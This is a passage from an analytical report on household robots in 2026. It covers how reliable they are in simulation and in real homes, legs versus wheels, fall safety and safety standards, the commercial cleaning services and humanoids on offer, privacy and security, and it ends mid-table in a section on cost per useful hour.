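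Simulators model friction and soft objects badly. Two of the teams checked their simulators against real robots. Wang and colleagues tested three models on opening a fridge, carrying a cup from a shelf to a desk and handling boxes on a conveyor. Each model made 20 simulated attempts and 10 real ones at each task.

| Average success rate | In simulation | On a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| XR-1 | 76.7% | 70.0% |
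| GR00T N1.7 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 50.0% | 46.7% |

Average scores in simulation and reality are close, and the models rank in the same order, but scores on single tasks agree much less well. Fast-WAM carried the cup in 85 per cent of simulated attempts and 50 per cent of real ones, while on the conveyor it managed 20 per cent in simulation and 50 per cent in reality. X Square Robot reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores, so the simulated scores account for about 70 per cent of the variation in the real ones. Simulation is therefore fairly good at showing which model is better, but a poor guide to whether a given robot will succeed at a particular task. The comparisons so far have covered laboratory versions of a few tasks, none in lived-in homes.

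In both real and simulated tests, robots usually struggle more with a new chore than with a new home. Every company can collect recordings of people clearing tables, so robots should do common chores reasonably well in a buyer's kitchen. Odd jobs, such as getting a toy out from behind a radiator, will remain new to them for years.

### How errors add up

As with the load of laundry earlier, small failure rates add up over a long chore. If a robot succeeds at each step with probability p, and one step's success doesn't affect the next, then

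chance of finishing a chore of n steps = pⁿ

A robot that completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time will finish a 20-step chore 36 per cent of the time. The completion rate for the whole chore rises to 82 per cent if the robot succeeds at 99 per cent of steps, and to 98 per cent if it succeeds at 99.9 per cent.

The LocoManiLab results roughly fit this formula. π0.5 succeeded at 84.4 per cent of familiar single skills, so the formula predicts 71 per cent for a task with two steps, 60 per cent for three and 51 per cent for four. It scored 51.0 per cent on tasks with two to four steps, at the bottom of that range. One likely reason is that the steps aren't independent. A robot that stops too far to the left of a drawer has completed the walking step but made the next one harder. XR-1 did better than the formula predicts, with 85.2 per cent on single skills and 75.1 per cent on the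 longer tasks.

The formula also assumes that a failed step ends the chore. This underestimates the chance of finishing, because a robot that drops a sock can pick it up again. The table shows how much retrying helps over 20 steps.

| Success per step | No recovery | Recovers from half its failures | Recovers from nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
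| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

If a robot completes each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, learning to recover from nine in ten failures helps more than raising that rate to 99 per cent. But a robot can recover only if it notices the failure and can undo it. It can pick up a dropped sock, but it can't restore a broken glass or a shrunken jumper.

Practice in the buyer's own home might raise the success rate of each step. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, found that ready-trained models often failed completely at new tasks but attempted roughly the right thing after a single demonstration. The robot then practised by itself, learning from whether each attempt succeeded, while a small added network adjusted the original model's movements. In simulation, this greatly improved models that started with success rates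 below 5 per cent. A real two-armed robot improved after about six hours of practice.

In principle, a family could show its robot once how the dishwasher racks slide out and leave it to practise overnight, but somebody or something would have to put the plates back after each attempt and tell the robot whether it had succeeded. Kowshik and colleagues also found that practice worked best for small changes, such as objects in slightly different positions, and that situations requiring a new way to handle the object remained difficult.

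### What would a household want to know?

A success rate doesn't tell a family how often it will have to get up from the sofa. Interventions per day would, and they are easy to estimate from the success rate per step:

interventions per day = steps per day × share of steps that fail without recovery

A family that gives its robot five 20-step chores a day will have to help it about five times a day if it succeeds at 95 per cent of steps, once a day at 99 per cent and once every ten days at 99.9 per cent. Helping it five times a day would be a nuisance, but helping it once every ten days is about as much trouble as looking after a washing machine.

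Among the sources above, only Weave reports interventions for a household chore. It describes the improvement in the text and shows the level of interventions on a chart. The academic tests report success rates for separate attempts, each starting with the robot in a position the researchers chose. WorldEdge comes closest to a normal day, because the robots did ten tasks in a row and their earlier mistakes could affect later tasks. Even the language model with ready-made skills completed all of the first five tasks in only 40 per cent of the sequences.

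These results include almost no data on breakages. The closest measure is a count of falls in LocoManiLab. Wang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 on ten bathroom tasks, using five different programs to keep the robot balanced. In the worst combination, the robot fell over in 22.8 per cent of the attempts that counted as successes, though a household would not consider those attempts successful.

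Companies publish speeds more often. RoboHorizon reports 165 items an hour for the order-packing robot, and Weave's home robot takes 30 to 90 minutes a load. Slow work is a serious drawback only if someone has to supervise the robot.

A buyer also needs to know how much of the work the robot does by itself. New Atlas complained that Weave advertises its human-assisted folding robot much as a company would advertise a fully autonomous one, and concluded that outsiders can't yet tell how close autonomous home robots are. A company could settle the question by publishing interventions per day, breakages per month and hours per chore for all its customers' homes, including those where the robot does badly.

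### When might robots be reliable at home?

Developers expect robots to be able to run a household fairly soon. In September 2025, Levine told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2030 was a median estimate for when robots could do so entirely by themselves.

Tesla has already missed a target for using humanoid robots in factory work, which is easier than household chores. In January 2025 Elon Musk told investors that several thousand of the company's Optimus humanoids would be doing useful work by the end of that year. In January 2026 he said that Tesla's factories were not yet using them in any material way.

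Rodney Brooks, whose argument about touch appears above, published a list of dated predictions in January 2018. He predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. The first of these dates has arrived. Wheeled robots running π0.5 tidied rooms in unfamiliar homes in 2025, a little ahead of Brooks's schedule, but they could not have climbed stairs. Brooks's 2025 forecast about humanoid dexterity can't be confirmed before late 2035.

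To meet Levine's date, robots would have to go from 95 per cent to 99.9 per cent success per step, which means cutting failures fiftyfold, or halving them between five and six times. Physical Intelligence has released a new model about every six months, and Weave's extra data and the company's practice runs each roughly halved some kind of failure. By a rough calculation, if every new model halved failures, robots would reach 99.9 per cent around 2029. The early halvings are probably the easiest, though, because as a robot improves, more of its remaining failures come from rare events, such as a child's hand in the drawer or a cracked plate, and companies have the fewest recordings of those.

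## Does a home robot need a human shape?

Physical Intelligence's robots tidied unfamiliar homes using two arms with two-fingered grippers, mounted on a wheeled base. Figure, Tesla and 1X are building humanoids instead. Figure's chief executive, quoted by Brooks, describes a choice between millions of different robots for separate tasks and one humanoid for all of them. He leaves out general-purpose robots on wheels, which are the main alternative to humanoids in the home.

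The case for the human shape has three premises. People built homes, stairs and tools to suit human bodies. A robot should learn more easily from video of people if its body resembles theirs. And one mass-produced body should cost less than many specialised ones.

### Stairs, doors and worktops

Any robot that can reach as high as a person and grip what a person grips can work in most of a home. The robots in π0.5, which had wheels and a torso that moved up and down, put dishes in sinks and cleared bedroom floors.

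Stairs are the exception. Suppose a family has its washing machine downstairs and its wardrobes upstairs. In the earlier laundry example, a wheeled robot could load the washer, move the wet clothes to the dryer and fold them, which takes a person 14 of the 22 minutes per load. Someone would still have to gather the clothes and put them away, which takes the other eight. Legs would therefore save no time in a flat, but up to eight minutes a load in this house if the robot can reliably climb stairs with a full basket.

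### Learning from people

Figure argues that a humanoid can learn directly from everyday video because it sees and moves much as a person does. The evidence for this is mixed. Human video helped Kareer and colleagues' robots, which had grippers instead of hands, but it did not help them use the grippers, so it may matter that a robot's hands resemble human ones. Legs matter little for learning from video, because most of that learning concerns what the hands do.

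π0.7's shirt-folding test also weakens the premise, because the model carried a skill over from small arms to heavy industrial ones, which Ai and colleagues describe as among the rarest in its training data. Both robots had two arms, however, so the test shows that size and strategy can differ, not that any body will do.

### One body for every job

Mass production makes general-purpose robots of any shape cheaper. Wheeled robots would be at least as easy to mass-produce as humanoids, and probably easier, because they have fewer parts. The repair site iFixit lists 75 joints in NEO: 44 in the hands, 14 in the arms, 12 in the legs and 5 in the neck and spine. π0.5 controlled its wheeled robots with 18 or 19 numbers at each time step.

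A robot's price doesn't yet depend closely on its shape. 1X charges $20,000 for NEO, while *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3, also sold as a humanoid, at $1,688. Brooks doubts that the price of capable robots can fall the way computing prices did, because a machine that lifts a person's loads can't keep shrinking. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as allowing for a fourfold reduction at most. That would bring NEO to about $5,000, and the same limit would apply to a wheeled robot that lifted as much.

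### Legs against wheels

| | Two legs | Wheels on a wide base |
|---|---|---|
| Stairs | Possible, but hard with a load | No |
| If the power fails | The robot falls | The robot stays upright |
| Energy to stand still | The motors keep working to balance | Almost none |
| Floor space | About as much as a person | More, because the base has to prevent tipping |
| Motors for moving about | 12 in NEO | A few |

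NEO's 842 watt-hour battery lasts four hours, so the robot uses about 210 watts on average for its legs, arms and computer together. That much electricity costs little, and a quick charge restores an hour of use in six minutes. Battery life is therefore a small disadvantage for a machine that can do a load of laundry and then return to its charger.

Limited floor space is one reason to give a home robot legs. If a 30 kg robot on wheels holds 25 kg, the most that NEO can carry, half a metre in front of its middle, their combined centre of mass moves forward by 23 centimetres (25 × 0.5 ÷ 55). The base has to reach at least that far ahead or the robot tips over. Designers can make the base heavier or wider, but either change makes the robot more awkward in a narrow kitchen. A legged robot can lean back or take a step to keep its balance.

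The important difference is whether a robot stays up by itself or has to keep balancing, and some robots on wheels have to balance. 1X's earlier robot EVE balanced on two wheels and weighed 183 pounds (83 kg), according to Sacra's *1X Technologies*. It would have toppled without power just as a walking robot does, and it weighed nearly three times as much as NEO.

### Hands against grippers

The usual robot hand still has a design from the 1960s, with two parallel fingers that open and close. Brooks notes that one German supplier sells over 1,000 versions of it, and that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work.

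*NEO's Hands* (1X, 2026) describes a hand with 25 joints, 22 in the fingers and palm and three in the wrist. Motors in the forearm pull tendons that bend the fingers, as muscles do in a human arm. In most robot hands, the motor turns 100 or 200 times for each turn of the joint, and friction in the gears masks the forces on the fingertips. 1X uses ratios of about 5 to 15, so the motor can measure a push on the finger. Sensors in the skin also register pressure and sideways pull, so NEO can detect when an object begins to slip.

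These hands partly answer Brooks's objection that robots lack touch. They have the sensors, but 1X still has to gather touch data from robots at work. The company has shown NEO zipping a jacket, screwing in light bulbs and pouring tea, but has not given success rates. Vargas (2026) also cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that good hands still need reliable software before they can do everyday chores.

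1X also reports wrist joints that lasted well beyond two million cycles under heavy loads. If a robot does 100 steps of housework a day and bends its wrist ten times in each, it would take about five and a half years to reach two million cycles. That would be adequate for an appliance, although a bench test doesn't expose the joints to breadcrumbs or hot fat as a kitchen would.

Robots with two-fingered grippers managed a range of tasks in the Robot Olympics, so 1X is too dismissive when it says such grippers can only pick, place and push. NEO's waterproof hands might matter more at home than their number of joints, since the robot can work at a sink and wash its hands between cleaning the toilet and making a salad. But none of this requires legs, because a company could put the same hands on a wheeled base.

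### When a walking robot falls

A standing robot has energy simply because its weight is off the ground. If it topples, the energy released is

energy (joules) = mass (kg) × 9.8 × height of the centre of mass (metres)

NEO is 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kg. The table assumes its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.84 metres, and compares NEO with a 70 kg robot of the same height.

| Situation | Energy |
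|---|---|
| 30 kg robot falls over | 247 J |
| 70 kg robot falls over | 576 J |
| 30 kg robot falls with a 25 kg load at a height of one metre | 492 J |
| 30 kg robot falls from the top of a 2.7-metre staircase | 1,041 J |
| 30 kg robot runs at 6.2 metres a second, NEO's listed top speed | 577 J |

A 25 kg bag of cement dropped from one metre delivers about 245 joules, so even the lighter robot could badly hurt a toddler. A person would rarely take all of that energy because some of it goes into the floor, and padding softens the blow by spreading it over a longer time. The head of a 1.68-metre robot that falls stiffly, like a plank, reaches the floor at about 7 metres a second (25 km/h), whether the robot weighs 30 kg or 70 kg.

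Low weight helps, but how a family uses the robot matters as much. A full load doubles the energy of NEO's fall, and a staircase, where legs are most useful, quadruples it. The case in the last row is easier to avoid, because a home robot has no reason to run and its maker can limit its speed.

The sums leave out the motors, which worry Brooks most. Human legs are springy and recycle energy from one step to the next, whereas most walking robots have stiff bodies and recover from a stumble by putting a lot of energy into their legs very quickly. If the recovery fails, the legs swing freely with that energy, and switching off the motors doesn't help because the legs are already moving. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot, which is impossible in most kitchens. He reports having been much too close to Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, when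 it fell a few years ago.

Brooks warns against judging the danger of large robots by small ones, which can seem harmless. Doubling every dimension of a robot makes it eight times as heavy, so Brooks multiplies the energy by eight. But the energy of a fall is 16 times as great, because the centre of mass is also twice as high.

Brooks's own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this argument, but the physics doesn't depend on it. Makers can still change the design. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) describes how 1X keeps the weight down and covers NEO from head to toe in a soft polymer lattice. Its tendons are meant to make its movements gentler than those of the stiff machines Brooks has in mind. iFixit lists a head injury criterion below 250 for NEO, a measure from car crash tests that combines how sharply and how long a blow accelerates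 the head. American crash rules allow 700 for an adult dummy, so a value below 250 is reassuring for an adult, but one number can't describe both a swinging arm and a whole robot landing on a child.

Software can also soften a fall. Around 2015, Sehoon Ha and Karen Liu wrote a program that chose how a robot should fall, from taking a single recovery step to rolling, and tried it on a small humanoid, according to The Robot Report. Factories can fence off walking robots, as a commenter apparently from Agility pointed out under Brooks's essay, but a family can't fence off a robot that is supposed to clear the table. The commenter called two years a conservative estimate for a factory robot that could safely leave its enclosure.

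### What the safety rules cover

ISO 13482, the International Organization for Standardization's safety standard for service robots, covers robots in homes, and its current edition dates from 2014. *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the next edition, has separate clauses on instability while moving, while carrying loads and in collisions. For many hazards, it requires the maker to look for a safe design, add safeguards, tell users about the remaining risk and test the result. The draft excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. 1X's home humanoid, NEO, has a listed top speed of 22 km/h, so 1X might have to slow it down for the new edition to apply.

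ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary, neither that text nor four related ones had been published when they were checked for a Robot Magazine guide.

The other standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need power to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. But ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* limits it to workplaces that keep the public out. It excludes household robots and robots whose speed and direction a remote operator controls entirely. Committee members were reviewing a draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to completion in 2028.

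European Union rules have legal force, unlike ISO standards, which are voluntary. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and sets health and safety requirements that makers must meet before they sell a machine. It may not apply to home robots, because it exempts household appliances for domestic use if the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules cover them, and NEO has Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and 5G. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum is clearly one, but a walking machine that can carry 25 kg is harder to classify. The 2024 ISO draft includes an annex that links its clauses to the regulation, so its drafters evidently expected the law to cover some service robots.

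If it does apply, European makers will have a legal duty to make a walking robot safe before any published standard fully explains how to prove that it is. This won't affect the first NEOs, because 1X is delivering mainly in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere from 2027. People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write these standards by 2028, with safety among the subjects.

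### What the human shape adds

Three of the four ways a home robot could differ from earlier appliances depend only on its being general-purpose. To do a large share of housework, a robot needs arms, a way of moving about and good software. It needs the same things to learn new chores through updates, although better hands would widen the choice of chores. Working unattended depends on reliability, and here a human shape is a disadvantage, because a robot that has to balance can fall on someone when its battery or software fails.

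A human shape helps most with the steps between machines, such as carrying, and mainly in homes with stairs. A family in a flat would lose little by choosing a robot with wheels. A family in a three-storey house might reasonably want one with legs, but it would save only a few minutes of carrying and the robot could fall down the stairs, which is the most dangerous kind of fall.

Brooks expects the market to move the same way. He forecasts that within about fifteen years, the robots people still call humanoids will have wheels for feet, one to three arms and, in many cases, two-fingered grippers.

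## What home robots could people buy or hire in 2026?

In late 2026, a household that wanted a general-purpose robot could order a humanoid and wait for delivery. In San Francisco, Los Angeles or Shenzhen, it could also book a robot to clean for an hour or more. In February, the research group Epoch AI had concluded in *Where autonomy works* that companies already used robots commercially for navigation tasks such as delivering food, but not for most household tasks. The table lists the main offers as of early December.

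| Offer | Price | Who controls the robot | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO, from 1X | $20,000, or $499 a month | Its software, with 1X staff steering it through chores it doesn't know | No customer delivery reported |
| Tau, San Francisco and Los Angeles | From $30 per robot per hour | One remote operator per robot, with help from software | About 200 cleanings by early November |
| Gatsby, San Francisco | $150 a visit | Software, probably with a remote operator for the hard parts | One cleaning described in public |
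| X Square, Shenzhen | 74 yuan ($10.70) for three hours | Software, next to a human cleaner | Booked up in March, number of homes unknown |

### Humanoids to order

1X has come closest to selling a humanoid to families. It opened orders for NEO in October 2025, promising delivery in 2026 to people who paid $20,000 and later delivery to subscribers. The subscription is $499 a month for at least six months, a minimum of $2,994, and the payments would reach the purchase price after about 40 months.

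Jang and colleagues promised that NEO would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. Owners can also schedule a list of chores. For a chore that NEO doesn't know, the owner books a "1X Expert", an employee who guides the robot remotely while the company records the session to teach NEO the task. Owners can also demonstrate tasks themselves with a headset and controllers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots*.

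At its launch, NEO depended on those employees for almost everything. Merritt (2025) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that the robot did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it. It also fell over sometimes. That trial is more than a year old, and 1X has since worked on the hands and the software, so the first customers will probably get a better robot than the one the reporter tried.

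No customer seems to have had a NEO at home by early December 2026. 1X first used the robots from its new factory in Hayward, California, for its own testing and research, including internal home tests. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of the year as the target for private deliveries. On 9 October, Mchunu (2026), in *1X NEO Review (2026)*, still described NEO as available for pre-order. In November, Koetsier (2026) wrote in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* about a NEO head without a body, which 1X proposes as a controller for household devices.

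1X may have delivered a few robots without announcing it, but companies in this business usually publicise even small achievements, as Gatsby did when it issued a press release after cleaning a single flat.

Orders appear to be running ahead of deliveries. 1X reports that buyers ordered its entire first year's production of 10,000 robots within five days, and it aims to make more than 100,000 a year by the end of 2027. Hardly anyone outside the company had seen the robot at work when they ordered, so some buyers may cancel when payment is due. 1X has also agreed to supply up to 10,000 NEOs between 2026 and 2030 to companies owned by the investment firm EQT, for use in factories, warehouses and health care.

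The other well-known projects are further from household use. Figure has announced a lease of about $600 a month for its Figure 03 humanoid, a fifth more than NEO's subscription, but there were no reports of one in a paying customer's home by early December. The start-up Sunday presented Memo, a home robot on wheels, in November 2025 and planned to begin a trial with selected families in late 2026, but had not published any results by early December. TechSpot reports that Sunday's co-founder Tony Zhao sees the lack of a "robotics internet" as a serious obstacle, the same shortage of data that worries Goldberg.

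Tesla, which missed its 2025 target for factory work, has fallen furthest behind its promises. In October 2026 Elon Musk delayed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027, blaming the hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He repeated that date in early December but did not say how many robots to expect (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*). Musk has long aimed to price Optimus below $20,000, so even if Tesla succeeds, it would cost about as much as NEO does now.

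### Tau's cleaning visits

Tau Robotics began sending humanoids into San Francisco homes in late July 2026. At first, customers needed an invitation and could book only one hour. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that Tau had eight humanoids in August and used most of them for development. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot cost $50,000 to make and that the pilot was open to 1,000 households.

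The robots vacuum, wipe surfaces, empty bins and clear away clutter. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* adds that they won't climb ladders, work outdoors, or handle biohazards, medication or cash. An adult has to stay home for the whole visit.

A Tau employee in San Francisco controls each robot while watching through its cameras. For some jobs, the operator lets the software do the work and takes over when necessary. For others, such as making a bed or folding laundry, the operator wears sensors and performs the movements, which the robot copies. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, says today's AI can't fully control a humanoid by itself (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*).

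Koch's co-founder, Cornelia Weinzierl, says the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Robot vacuums have done both jobs for years, so the humanoid's software gives a household little that it couldn't get from an appliance, and the operator does the other chores.

*MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how an MIT Technology Review reporter tested the service without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was over. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and Tau did not charge for the visit. The second visit went better, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. The reporter found the robots thorough but slow.

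Goldberg had been more pessimistic before that test, telling the television station ABC7 that he would be very surprised if the robots could do anything close to a useful job of cleaning a house, since even picking things up off the floor is hard for them. He may well be right about robots that work by themselves, but Tau's robots do clean when a person steers them. Their bodies therefore already seem good enough for basic work, and the software is the larger obstacle.

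Slowness may not matter much to customers who can do something else while the robot works. In *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home*, Min interviews Tammie Siew, a customer who was happy to wait a little longer, and read or work, if it meant not having to clean the toilet.

The service is growing but still tiny. Tau had cleaned more than 50 flats after about a month, and Weinzierl put the total at a couple of hundred cleanings by early November. That is roughly two a day, which one or two human cleaners could manage. By December, Tau's website also listed Los Angeles and offered visits of up to three hours, usually with two robots, to households it chose from a waiting list.

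In November, a weekly visit by two robots cost $60 and a one-off visit cost $100. If both visits last an hour, regular customers still pay the original $30 per robot, and one-off customers pay $50 if they also get two robots. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) explains that Tau sets its prices with data collection in mind, so customers get a cheap clean in exchange for letting the company train robots in their homes. The price is therefore a poor guide to what the service costs to run.

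### Gatsby and X Square

Gatsby charges $150 a visit for a humanoid robot to clean a flat of any size, and says human cleaning services in San Francisco usually charge $150 to $300. Gatsby (2026) announced that on 14 May it had done the first humanoid cleaning for a consumer in the United States, for someone picked at random from its waiting list. The robot spent about three hours in the flat with no human cleaner present, according to Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150*.

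Reports disagree about who was controlling the robot. PYMNTS describes Gatsby's service as autonomous, with no live operator. According to Geekspin, Gatsby has clarified that a remote operator may take over the harder parts. The press release doesn't mention control. On a personal website, the founder, Aron Frishberg (2026), lists "the ability to operate autonomously in a real home" as part of the platform Gatsby is building, which suggests the company hasn't finished it.

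The robot tests described earlier also support Geekspin's account. A robot that cleaned a stranger's flat for three hours without help would have been far ahead of every model tested. Gatsby probably uses operators for much of each visit, unless it limits visits to the easiest jobs.

Gatsby doesn't build robots. Frishberg plans to use whichever humanoid works best at the time and compares Gatsby with software that lets customers switch between AI models from different companies. This spares Gatsby the cost of developing a robot, but the service can't get much better until other companies' robots do.

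X Square, which ran one of the simulated tests described earlier, sends a robot with a human cleaner to homes in Shenzhen. Shenzhen Daily's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026) describes a visit in March. The robot put away shoes, toys and books, wiped surfaces, cleaned the cat's litter box and replaced the bin liners. The cleaner talked to the client and did the deep disinfection and mite removal. The robot and the cleaner folded the duvet together.

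A three-hour visit from X Square's robot and a human cleaner costs 74 yuan, about half the price of a cleaner alone. The company can hardly cover its costs at that price, but it may want publicity or, like Tau, recordings from real homes. The low price also makes demand hard to interpret. One resident could not find a free slot for nearly two weeks, but many people would book a cleaner at half price without caring about the robot.

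### Arms for vacuum cleaners and robots for hobbyists

Other companies are adding abilities to machines that people already buy. In 2025 the Chinese company Roborock released the Saros Z70, a robot vacuum with an arm that unfolds from the top and picks up light objects, such as socks, so that the robot can clean underneath. The Z70 costs far more than an ordinary robot vacuum, and the arm takes over only this one small job.

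Weave's folding robot, which customers can rent by the month, is a similar step for laundry. The family uses its own washer and dryer, and the robot does the folding, which took ten of the 22 minutes of human work in the earlier laundry example. Someone still has to carry the clothes to the robot and put them away afterwards.

Hobbyists can buy the two-armed Nori A3 for $1,688, less than four months of NEO's subscription. Teaching it to do anything useful is harder. An owner could adapt an open model such as π0.5, but in the LocoManiLab tests π0.5 failed at most new tasks even after 51.5 hours of demonstrations, which is longer than most people would spend teaching a robot to tidy.

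### Where most humanoids go

Home services are a very small part of the humanoid business. Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers worldwide installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that only a few thousand of them do any work and that customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Zhou's total is one executive's estimate, and there was no comparable figure for 2026 by early December. But Tau's eight robots would be 0.04 per cent of his total, so even a large error would hardly change the proportions.

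Rentals follow the same pattern. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT launched a rental platform called Sharebot in December 2025, with prices from 3,500 yuan (about $517) a day, including delivery and a human operator. Sharebot took more than 5,500 orders in three months, more than 25 times the number of cleanings Tau did in a slightly longer period. Customers wanted the robots for corporate parties, shop promotions and livestreams.

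Humanoids have done little paid work in industry either. Agility Robotics, which makes Digit, became the first specialist humanoid company listed on an American stock exchange in November 2026. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $174,362, and it sold no robots in that time. Customers had confirmed only one of its deployments.

If 1X carried out its plans, the number of humanoids in homes would rise quickly. Ten thousand NEOs would equal half of all the humanoids in Zhou's estimate for 2025, and most would go to homes. According to The Next Web, most humanoid makers' output is still in the hundreds.

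### Cameras, recordings and remote strangers

A robot needs cameras to tidy a home, and companies want to keep the footage as training data. Tau is unusually open about this. Its robots have cameras on the head and both wrists, and they record the layout of rooms, the robot's own measurements and every command from the operator. Customers can't opt out of recording. Tau describes the video as the training data itself and doesn't blur people's faces, although it promises never to run facial recognition on them.

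The operator watches the live video during the visit. Supervisors and support staff can see the footage if there is a complaint or a safety problem. Tau's engineers and the contractors that store and process its data also have access. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator can speak to the customer but can't hear a reply. That protects private conversations, but a customer can't stop the robot by shouting to the operator.

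Tau's robots enter bedrooms and bathrooms only if the customer asks for those rooms to be cleaned, and customers can put other rooms and objects off limits. Tau keeps the footage indefinitely unless a customer requests deletion, and its terms give it a permanent, worldwide licence to use the recordings. It also keeps a record of each job for seven years. Deletion requests work best soon after the visit, because Tau can't remove a video from a model that has already learned from it. Guests and children who appear in the recordings may not have agreed to being filmed or to Tau's use of the footage.

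The recordings are valuable. Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, estimates that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data. A couple of hundred visits of about an hour, some with two robots, would have given Tau 200 to 400 hours of recordings in little more than three months. That is comparable to the 400 hours of household recordings used to train π0.5, and Tau's customers paid for the visits.

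NEO raises similar questions for longer because it would stay in the house, whereas Tau's robots leave after the visit. It would use its cameras whenever it worked, whether or not a 1X employee was involved. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who worries that police with a warrant could obtain the stored footage. The same worry applies to any security camera footage that a company stores, but a security camera doesn't normally follow people from room to room. 1X says it has privacy safeguards.

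Many people may accept the loss of privacy for a cheap or convenient service. According to The Robot Report, Kyle Vogt, who is developing a home robot at The Bot Company, points out that Uber and Airbnb are widely used despite privacy concerns. Tau's waiting list fits that view, but the people on it have already decided that they don't mind the cameras, so it can't show how everyone else feels.

### Security flaws and the American import bar

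Someone who hacks a robot could misuse its cameras and arms. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. A nearby attacker could take full control of a robot and use it to infect others within range. Fortune has also reported that a man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums.

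A hacked humanoid with working hands could do more harm than a hacked vacuum, which can film a family's floor. 1X advertises opening the door to guests as one of NEO's first skills, so a hacked NEO might let in an intruder.

In late July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots into the United States because of unpatched security flaws. The FCC regulates radio equipment, including any robot with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The ban doesn't affect robots already in the country.

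Tau launched its service in the same week, using robots built on Unitree hardware that it fits with its own cameras, claws and computers. It can keep using the robots it has, but if it still has eight and sends two to most homes, it can serve only about four homes at a time. To expand, it will need a supplier outside China or a change in the rule. Gatsby can, at least in principle, switch suppliers more easily. 1X gains an advantage because it builds NEO in California, including the motors, batteries and sensors.

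The ban could also make humanoids more expensive for Americans, because Unitree's G1 costs much less than Tesla's target price for Optimus, according to The Next Web. PYMNTS describes the rule as covering humanoids and four-legged machines, so a Chinese robot vacuum with an arm seems to be exempt, even though it can also film a home. Chinese households can still buy from Unitree or hire X Square, so they may get cheap home robots sooner than American households.

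### Which offers are incremental?

The four tests for a break with earlier appliances give different results for what companies promise and what they have shown.

| | Large share of housework | Steps between machines | Works unattended | New chores by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | Promised | Promised, with remote help at first | Promised | Promised |
| Tau | Much of the cleaning, during visits | Yes, with an operator | No | Vacuuming and mopping so far |
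| Gatsby | Cleaning, dishes and laundry, during visits | Yes, probably with an operator | Unclear | Depends on other companies' robots |
| X Square | Tidying and wiping, during visits | Yes | No, a cleaner is present | Possible |
| Robot vacuum with an arm | No | Clears small things off the floor | Mostly | Limited by the arm |

The robot vacuum with an arm is a small improvement because it is still a floor cleaner, but one that needs slightly less help. Tau's service uses much more advanced machines, but for the customer it is close to hiring a cleaner, because each visit happens at an agreed time, covers some of the work and has a person in control throughout. X Square's customers do hire a cleaner. Gatsby would be different if its robots worked alone, though a family would still have to do everything that came up between visits.

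NEO could be a significant change because it would always be in the home, where it could do small jobs that nobody books a cleaner for. Whether it succeeds will depend on how often owners need help from a remote expert. If each of 10,000 owners booked one half-hour session a week, 1X would need 5,000 hours of remote work a week, or about 125 full-time operators. If they each needed a session every day, 1X would need about 875 operators, and NEO would be more like a remote cleaning service than an appliance.

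## When would a home robot be worth its price?

Remote experts add to 1X's costs, but a family sees only the price, and whether $499 a month is a lot depends on how much work the robot does for it. A simple measure is

cost per useful hour = monthly cost ÷ useful hours per month

where a useful hour is work that a person would have needed an hour to do. If a robot spends three hours on washing-up that a person could finish in 20 minutes, it has done a third of a useful hour.

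### The cost of a useful hour

The table applies this to NEO's two prices. The purchase column spreads $20,000 over five years, or $333 a month, and leaves out repairs and power.

| Useful hours a day | Subscription, $499 a month | Purchase, $333 a month |
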